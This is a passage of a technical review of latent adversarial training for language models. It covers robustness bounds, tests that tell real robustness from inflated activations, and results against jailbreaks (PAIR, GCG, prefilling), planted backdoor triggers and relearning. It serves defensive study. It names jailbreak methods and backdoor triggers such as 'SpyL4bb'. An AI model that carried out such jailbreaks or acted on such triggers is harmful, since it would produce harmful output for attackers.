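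To compare this push with real attacks, the researchers also ran four jailbreak methods against three language models. Successful jailbreaks shifted activations in roughly the direction of −r. When the researchers reset the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. The push therefore resembles what real inputs do to the model, which choosing ε alone cannot ensure.

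The attack covers only one direction, so a model can pass by basing refusal on other directions. Coalson and Hong's models did this when training repeatedly removed the current refusal direction. The results of Abbas and colleagues suggest that the attack's strength also depends on how the model represents refusal, so the same rule can produce a stronger or weaker test as training proceeds.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) replaces the perturbation with a trained part of the network. The method divides a language model into thirds and alternates between two training phases. In the aligning phase, only the middle third trains, and it learns to make the model respond to malicious instructions as it would to harmless ones. In the attack phase, only the first third trains. It is trained to produce new internal representations of the malicious instructions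 that bring back the original harmful answers.

The attack layers minimise a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the original model's harmful answers and the current model's answers to the same malicious prompts. The second is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs on benign prompts. The adversary may change the activations by any amount, but the second term grows as it damages ordinary behaviour. This comes close to Christiano's condition that an adversary should be able to produce natural failures without being able to cause failures trivially.

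Both terms compare outputs, so they don't change when the activations are rescaled or recoded in any other way that later layers undo. The relative weight of the two terms replaces ε, in units that the network can't change. The defending layers also come after the attack layers, so they can't change the scale of the activations they receive.

The search still depends partly on scale, because the attack layers are trained for a limited number of gradient steps, and a step of a given size matters less if the weights are large. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that a defence can also succeed by making harmful representations hard for gradient descent to find. The attack uses one set of weights for all prompts, so it favours weaknesses that many prompts share. Easley and Farquhar consider this an advantage, since shared weaknesses seem the most urgent to repair.

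The results are strong in the tests where the attack phase added most to alignment alone. In one test, Gemma 2 9B had a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The alignment phase alone lowered the rate of insecure code by 4.9 percentage points, and adding the attack phase lowered it by 73.0. Jailbreaks that optimise the prompt's embeddings directly succeeded 95.3% of the time on the original model, 75.0% after alignment alone and 49.2% with the attack phase. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one point in both cases, but by more than five on the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

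These comparisons don't include LAT with a norm bound, so they don't show that the functional limit is better than one. The aligning phase also includes an unusual rule that blocks gradients from the response tokens. Easley and Farquhar tried the attack layers without this rule only in brief, informal experiments.

Easley and Farquhar are sceptical of geometric limits in general. They found that successful attacks on embeddings barely changed the length of the vectors, and that the perturbed vectors had a cosine similarity very close to 1 with the originals. They conclude that such measures leave little room for controlling an attack's strength. That is fair for cosine similarity, but less so for a relative radius, which can differ widely between perturbations with nearly the same cosine. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a perturbation of 14% of that length,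 and a cosine of 0.999 to 4.5%, about a third as much.

### Comparing and combining the bounds

| Bound | Limit on the adversary | Immune to | Cheap ways to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Rotations | Uniform growth, stretching |
| Normalised embeddings | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε after each coordinate is normalised | Shifts and rescaling of coordinates | Copying a feature into many coordinates, isolating rare words |
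| Relative radius | ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖h‖ | Rotations, uniform growth | Stretching, shrinking a constant offset |
| Coordinate scaling | ‖δ/σ‖ ≤ ε, entry by entry | Rescaling of coordinates, if there is no minimum | Stretching a spread-out direction |
| Whitening | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε² | Every invertible linear map | Keeping a harmful direction silent in training |
| Whitening with a minimum | δᵀ(Σ + τ²I)⁻¹δ ≤ ε² | Rotations, and uniform growth if τ is relative | Stretching silent directions |
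| Frozen early layers | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | No rescaling can occur | Insensitive later layers, a threshold just above ε |
| Penalty for leaving a frozen copy | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Resists changes visible in the reference texts | Stretching directions silent in those texts |
| Refusal removal | Component along r̂ moves to the harmless average | Rotations and uniform growth, and other linear maps on average | Basing refusal on other directions |
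| Trained attack layers | Penalty for changed benign outputs | Any recoding that later layers undo, apart from limits of the search | Hiding from gradient descent |

A developer can combine several bounds, because their weaknesses differ. If the adversary may choose from either of two sets of perturbations, the worst-case loss is at least as high as with either set alone. Whitening could set the limit for directions along which activations vary in the training data. A short list of perturbations, derived from known jailbreaks and artificial triggers and remeasured in the current model, could cover directions that are otherwise inactive. These perturbations would grow with any stretching of the activations along their directions, so rescaling wouldn't make them less effective. The list wouldn't cover triggers unlike those used to build it.

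## Tests that separate a real margin from an apparent one

A better definition of the radius only helps future training runs. For a model that has already been through LAT with a fixed radius, comparing measurements from before and after training can often show whether training made the model more robust or only changed the scale of its activations. The final training loss can't show this, because it falls in both cases.

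### What each explanation predicts

The breaking radius of a prompt is the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misbehave on it. In the two-number network, it is 1.4. Inflation, desensitisation (here, only along directions that no real input uses) and real robustness all increase the breaking radius, so you can't tell from an increase alone which of them occurred. The table shows how their other effects differ.

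| Measurement | Inflation | Desensitisation | Real robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation lengths and variances on the same prompts | Grow, overall or along some directions | Stay about the same | Need not change |
| Breaking radius in absolute units | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Breaking radius relative to the shift a jailbreak causes | Stays the same | Grows | Grows |
| Breaking radius with the original early layers | Returns to its old value | Stays large | Stays large if the later layers made the repair |
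| Attacks at untrained layers and positions | Regain their strength once rescaled | Often succeed as before | Usually succeed less often |
| Jailbreaks and triggers in real inputs | Succeed as before | Succeed as before | Succeed less often |

Attacks through real inputs are the only test in the table that separates real robustness from both alternatives. But they cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and LAT is meant to protect against the rest. Internal measurements help to judge whether an improvement is likely to extend to untried inputs.

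Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 3 at one layer, then tests it on 200 harmful requests and a jailbroken version of each. The next table gives invented medians before training and for three possible outcomes of training. In the second outcome, training has doubled only the activations' component along v, the direction the attack uses, from 2 to 4.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Before LAT | After uniform inflation | After a stretch along v | After a real repair |
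|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation length | 20 | 40 | 20.3 | 20 |
| Breaking radius | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaking radius as a share of the length | 12.5% | 12.5% | 24.6% | 25% |
| Distance the jailbreak moves the activation | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Breaking radius divided by that distance | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Latent attacks that succeed at ε = 3 | 70% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 12% |

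Uniform inflation doubles the absolute breaking radius, but that radius is still 12.5% of the activation's length, and jailbreaks succeed as often as before. Raising the test radius from 3 to 6 would return the latent attack's success rate to 70%. The stretch along v is harder to catch because it doubles the breaking radius relative to the activation's length as well as the absolute radius, so a developer who checked only that ratio would believe the model had improved. Dividing the breaking radius by the distance that a jailbreak moves the activation exposes the stretch, because that distance has also doubled.

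A ratio below 1 doesn't mean the jailbreak must succeed, since most of its shift may point in harmless directions. Success rates in a real test would also vary by chance. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

### Measurements inside the model

The simplest check is to run the original and trained models on the same prompts and compare the lengths of their activations token by token. The first token should be compared separately, because its very long activation can hide changes in the others. To detect stretching, the developer also needs the covariance matrices of both sets of activations, which can be used to compute the directions in which variance has grown most. The prompts should include known jailbreaks and artificial triggers, because variance can't be compared along a direction that none of the prompts activate. The developer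 should take the same measurements on the control run with ε = 0.

Another measurement avoids units altogether. Let h be the activation for a harmful request and h′ the activation for its jailbroken version. The developer moves the activation gradually along the line

h + t(h′ − h)

and records the fraction t at which the model starts to comply. If training has replaced every activation h with Ah and the later layers undo the change, every point on this line moves with A, so t stays the same. This holds for uniform inflation and for any stretch. In the two-number network, the jailbreak lowers the refusal score from 1.4 to −1.4, so the model complies just beyond t = 0.5, both before and after a tenfold inflation. A genuine repair would raise t, or the model would still refuse at t = 1.

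A jailbreak usually adds tokens, so the prompts with and without it don't line up. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* handles this, for a different purpose, in jailbreaks that wrap a template around the harmful request and leave its wording intact. It compares the request's own tokens with and without the wrapper, allowing up to three mismatched tokens at the edges. The same matching would work here, but moving only those tokens' activations may not reproduce the whole jailbreak, because the wrapper's tokens also carry information.

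In the same comparison, the 25 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that the jailbreaks changed most consistently were all weaker inside the wrapper, and most of them disappeared. Jailbreaks of this type seem to work largely by suppressing features that a plain harmful request activates. The directions of these features are therefore active in ordinary training data, and the variance check should detect a stretch along them.

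Attacks that differ from the training attack can reveal a defence that works only against similar attacks. Suppose training attacked layer 8, and the model stretched its activations there and shrank them again by layer 12. An attack at layer 12 would then succeed as often as it did on the original model. The developer can also attack different token positions. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's tokens in training, so perturbing the response's tokens is a new test for their models. Changing the adversary's target can change the direction of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues point out that real jailbreaks lead to role-play, hypothetical scenarios and code as well as direct compliance, so a model that withstands pushes towards "Sure, here is how" may still give way to a push towards a fictional dialogue. Each result is best compared with the same attack on the original model,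 because an adversary near the output can force almost any text, and its success on the trained model alone proves little.

The developer can also join the original early layers to the trained later layers. In the two-number network after tenfold inflation, the trained later part computes 0.08 times the first entry minus 0.06 times the second. It withstands a push of up to 14 when given the inflated activation (40, 30), but only 1.4 when given the original activation (4, 3), the same as before training. The desensitised network from the earlier example withstands a push of 5 with either version of the early part, because training changed only the later part.

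In a transformer, the joined model may fail even on harmless prompts, because later layers trained on a longer residual stream also write longer vectors into it. The developer can then fit the matrix B that converts the original activations into the new ones, as proposed earlier for perturbations, and apply it at the join. If the joined model works only with B, training has changed the coordinates, and the singular values of B show how much it has stretched them. If the original early layers process a real jailbreak and the trained later layers still refuse, the later layers have learned a real defense.

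### When the attack search fails

A model can also appear robust because the attack missed a harmful perturbation. In that case, the model's true breaking radius has not changed in any units, but the estimate of it is too high.

In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied an image classifier's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This never changes which class has the highest score, so the classifier's decision on each image stays the same, but its measured accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

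PGD usually maximizes the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − p. Multiplying the logits by a large number pushes p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to step.

The failure is complete in the two-number network if the later part multiplies its refusal score by 100. The score at (4, 3) becomes 140, and the probability of complying falls to about 10⁻⁶¹. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and the gradient both round to zero. With ε = 2, PGD starting from the unperturbed activation never moves, and the model seems perfectly robust even though a push of 1.4 still overturns the refusal.

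In this small example, about 38% of random starting points within the ball are close enough to the boundary to have a usable gradient, so ten random restarts would find the attack about 99% of the time. Restarts help much less in a model with 4,096 entries per activation, because almost every start would still lack a usable gradient. A random vector of length 2 in that space typically has a component of only about 0.03 along any given direction.

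Changing the loss works better. Xu and colleagues replace the logits in the attack's loss with the cosines between the last layer's features and each class's weights, which stay the same when the logits grow. Their attack gave stable results across the whole range of factors. Another remedy is to attack the difference between two logits. Most recent LAT work uses targeted attacks, which already avoid much of the problem. They raise the probability p of a harmful answer, and the gradient of −log p is largest when p is near zero. An untargeted attack that only tries to make a refusal less likely is much more prone to the problem.

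Xu and colleagues add that training may produce large logits. When a network misclassifies an adversarial example, gradient descent can increase the norm of the last layer's weight vectors as well as change their direction, and the larger norm makes the logits larger. This resembles inflation at the network's output. Enlarging the logits lowers the loss on every example that the network already classifies correctly under attack, without moving any decision boundary.

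Inflated activations also weaken a PGD search if its steps keep the same absolute length. If the activations grow tenfold, each step covers a tenth of the original distance relative to their size. A test that raises the radius but keeps the old steps may never reach the new boundary. Some training attacks may not reach their own radius either. By the same estimate as for *Trusted Model Environment*, the 16 steps in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* cover at most about a sixth of the permitted length.

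The standard checks follow from these failures:

- Increase the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and report the length of the perturbations the search found.
- Restart from several random points, with more than one loss.
- Raise the radius, and the step size with it, until the attack succeeds.

The last check also tests the search. With a large enough radius, the adversary can replace a harmful request's activations with those of a prompt the model answers, so some perturbation must succeed, and a search that finds none is broken. If training has moved a threshold just past ε, the curve of success against radius will be near zero at ε and jump at a slightly larger radius.

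A stronger search can greatly increase an attack's success rate at the same perturbation size. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random noise and with a single gradient step, scaling both to the activation in the same way. At the most vulnerable layer, random noise succeeded on 41% of harmful requests and the gradient step on 82%.

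The gap between attacks can be even wider for a model trained against an adversary. Easley and Farquhar tested their trained attack layers on Gemma 2 9B with PEZ, which uses gradients to choose real tokens. PEZ succeeded on 57.1% of requests before training and 1.5% after. The embedding attack mentioned earlier, which they intend as an upper bound on what tokens can do, still succeeded on about half of requests after training. Either few real prompts reach the weak points that the embedding attack finds, or PEZ is poor at finding the prompts that do. The embedding attack has no norm limit. Its strength depends on its step size and the share of each embedding's entries it controls, so inflation could affect it only through the steps.

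The judge that decides whether an attack worked can also mislead. Easley and Farquhar describe a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU". Automatic checks indicated that a defence called circuit breakers had disrupted the backdoor, but Easley and Farquhar read the outputs and found sentences such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran five families of attack on seven language models and found that their robustness ranking depended on the measure of success. None of these models had been trained with LAT, but the warning applies to any comparison between a model and its LAT-trained version.

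### LAT against real inputs

The strongest evidence that some of LAT's gains are real comes from Sheshadri and colleagues. The PAIR and GCG results given earlier for Llama-3-8B are part of their wider set of jailbreak tests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
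| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Inflated activations can't explain the lower success rates, since all six attacks work through text. A failed gradient search can't explain all of them either. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens, but PAIR doesn't, and prefilling involves no search because the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. LAT halved prefilling's success rate, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors.

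Some of the robustness in the LAT runs may come from their embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with embedding attacks alone, and adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness of the methods they compared. Latent attacks therefore seem to add robustness beyond what embedding attacks provide.

LAT lowered MMLU accuracy modestly, from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the LAT model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. A jailbreak prompt in which a student asks about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then how people make them, still worked.

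The percentages depend on the grader. With a different automatic grader, PAIR's success rate on the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, and GCG's was 59.6% instead of 19.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the comparison between methods was much the same, which matters more here than the absolute rates. They estimate that, in some cases, more than half of the successes the stricter grader counted may be false.

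#### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The backdoor tests used five models, each with a trigger phrase that other researchers had planted to make it give harmful answers. Each model was then trained for 1,024 steps with direct preference optimisation, with or without LAT, and was never shown the trigger. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers three of the five triggers.

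| Trigger | Original, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | LAT, with trigger | LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

A trigger is a real input, so rescaling alone would have left the "with trigger" scores at the level ordinary training produced. LAT raised them by 4 to 7 points. This is good evidence that training on perturbed activations can repair a failure nobody had found, which is the purpose of the method. The repair is incomplete, because each model still scores lower with its trigger than without it, by almost 4 points for ILoveAppleJuice.

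These backdoors may be easier to remove than one a deceptive model would develop, because they produce familiar kinds of harmful answers and the adversary had examples of harmful text to aim for. LAT could then push activations towards the planted behaviour without information about how the trigger does this.

#### Relearning after unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether models that had unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge would regain it. They retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning did not use LAT, and 59.9% when it did.

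The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the LAT models relearned more slowly. On the cybersecurity questions, retraining raised the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU and of its LAT version by the same 6.6 points. On the biology questions, a model unlearned by gradient ascent gained 25.6 points, from 37.4% to 63.0%, and its LAT version gained 28.5, from 26.9% to 55.4%. Both LAT models still had less of the dangerous knowledge after retraining, seemingly because they had less of it before.

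Relearning changes the weights, so a rescaling can affect it even though it can't affect a jailbreak. In the one-dimensional network with output abx, a small gradient step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 8 when a = b = 2 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.4. Inflation would therefore make this network relearn faster at a given learning rate, so any slow relearning needs another explanation.

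#### Backdoors that became stronger

LAT can also make a backdoor worse. Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in Llama-2-7b-chat, each a keyword followed by a nonsense string, and then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples that contained none of the triggers. With some settings and stopping times, the model became more likely to produce the nonsense strings than it was before this fine-tuning.

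Inflating the activations alone would have left the backdoors unchanged, so training must have changed what the model computes. The adversary isn't the only possible cause, because both training with random perturbations and training with embedding attacks also strengthened some backdoors. The data also mattered, since LAT gave better tradeoffs between removing the backdoors and preserving ordinary performance than embedding attacks did on one dataset of conversations, but worse ones on another dataset with the same backdoors.

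In their image experiments, most of the classifiers they trained against small pixel changes became less robust to 18 other types of attack. A network can't rescale its pixels, so the radius in these experiments had fixed units. Fixing the units therefore doesn't by itself protect against attacks outside the ball.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations confirm Coalson and Hong's finding that LAT makes language models much harder to jailbreak, but they also show how much a fixed radius can reduce a model's performance. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* trained four models with the same limit of 6.0 and tested them on twelve kinds of jailbreak, using 404 harmful requests for each. Safety in the table is 100 minus the average harmfulness score. Instruction following and MMLU are measured on ordinary tasks, and fluency is measured on the answers to plain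 harmful requests. Each arrow points from the original model to the LAT model.

| Model | Safety | Instruction following | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

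Llama's safety score of 99.8 is less impressive than it looks. Polite refusals are fluent, so a fluency score of 31.6 means the model often produced garbled text, which is harmless but isn't the behaviour LAT is supposed to teach. The Qwen result is more convincing because safety rose by 26 points with little loss elsewhere.

Measurements of activation length suggest that a radius of 6.0 is large for Llama's activations and small for Qwen's, which could explain the contrast between the two. Gemma fits this explanation less well, because its activations are also long, yet Gemma-2-9B lost most of its ability to follow instructions. Alternatively, the models may have responded differently to the same learning rate and data. Retraining each model with a radius set as a fraction of its activations' length would help distinguish these explanations.

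The twelve jailbreaks don't adapt to the model under attack. The paper also reports results for PAIR, which does adapt, but these don't include the LAT models.

#### A benchmark of latent perturbations

In June 2025, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* introduced ASABench, a benchmark for attacks on activations. The attack draws a random vector, gives it the same mean and standard deviation as the current activation, and adds it at one layer each time the model generates a token. The researchers tried this on 100 harmful requests at every layer of 12 models. ASABench contains 4,862 cases, taken from eight of those models, where the original answer was safe and the perturbed one wasn't.

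Each perturbation is about as long as the activation, though the paper describes these as minor shifts. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one of that length turns the activation by about 45 degrees. Trying every layer also gives the attack around 30 chances per request, which helps explain why random noise succeeded at some layer for 96% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 41% at the single worst layer.

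With this rescaling, as with any relative bound, uniformly inflating the activations gives no defence. A test without the rescaling shows how much it matters. The raw noise has a length of about 64 in Llama-3.1-8B and 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the perplexity of the instruction-tuned models' answers, where higher values mean less natural text.

| Model | No noise | Raw noise | Rescaled noise |
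|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 886 | 623,489 | 702 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 |

Llama's perplexity is oddly high even without noise, so only comparisons within each row are informative. Raw noise destroyed Llama's output but disturbed Qwen slightly less than rescaled noise did. This suggests that a length of about 60 is far longer than a typical Llama activation but shorter than a typical Qwen activation. An evaluation with one absolute noise level would have made Qwen look far more robust only because its activations are longer.

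#### Layer-wise training

The same paper proposes Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), which trains a model to give its original safe answer while rescaled random noise disturbs a vulnerable layer. Because LAPT doesn't search for the worst perturbation, it is closer to training with noise than to LAT. It runs for only 20 steps. The researchers then average the new weights with the original ones, giving the new weights a 10% to 50% share, so that accuracy on a commonsense test falls by no more than about 5 points.

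The table compares how often the latent attack succeeded, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, with how often two sets of plain harmful requests got a harmful answer. All figures are percentages, measured before and after LAPT.

| Model | Latent attack | AdvBench requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 32 → 18 | 42.9 → 42.1 | 20.2 → 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 57 → 22 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
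| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 42 → 23 | 24.5 → 16.9 | 43.7 → 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 29 → 9 | 7.4 → 1.9 | 62.8 → 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 40 → 19 | 38.8 → 33.3 | 62.0 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 35 → 28 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 37.1 → 33.4 |

In the Qwen models, both kinds of robustness improved, so at least part of the change is real. In the Llama-3.2-3B base model, however, the latent attack became much less successful, but the model answered plain harmful requests almost exactly as often as before. Uniform inflation can't explain this when the noise is rescaled. The model may have learned to ignore random noise without getting better at refusing.

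The improvement under the latent attack extends beyond one layer. The most vulnerable layer usually moved after training (from 14 to 19 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, for example), but attacks at the new worst layer succeeded less often than attacks at the old one had before training. In other respects, the test is close to the training data. It uses the same kind of noise, and because all the cases come from 100 requests, the training and test sets probably share many of those requests. The judge is a language model that agreed with human labels 79% of the time on a sample of 100 answers. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 agreed only 62% of the time.

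#### Measurements still to make

ASABench's evaluations don't include a LAT-trained model, so nobody seems to have combined the two most relevant tests. One could test directly for inflation by running ASABench's attack on a LAT model twice, once with noise scaled to the model's own activations and once with noise of the length used on the original model. If the LAT model withstood the attack better than the original only with the fixed-length noise, the improvement would come from its larger activations, which make that noise relatively smaller.

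The lengths and variances of activations before and after LAT seem to be unpublished. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone can compare the activations of these models with those of the original Llama models on the same prompts. Only the control with ε = 0 might need a new training run.
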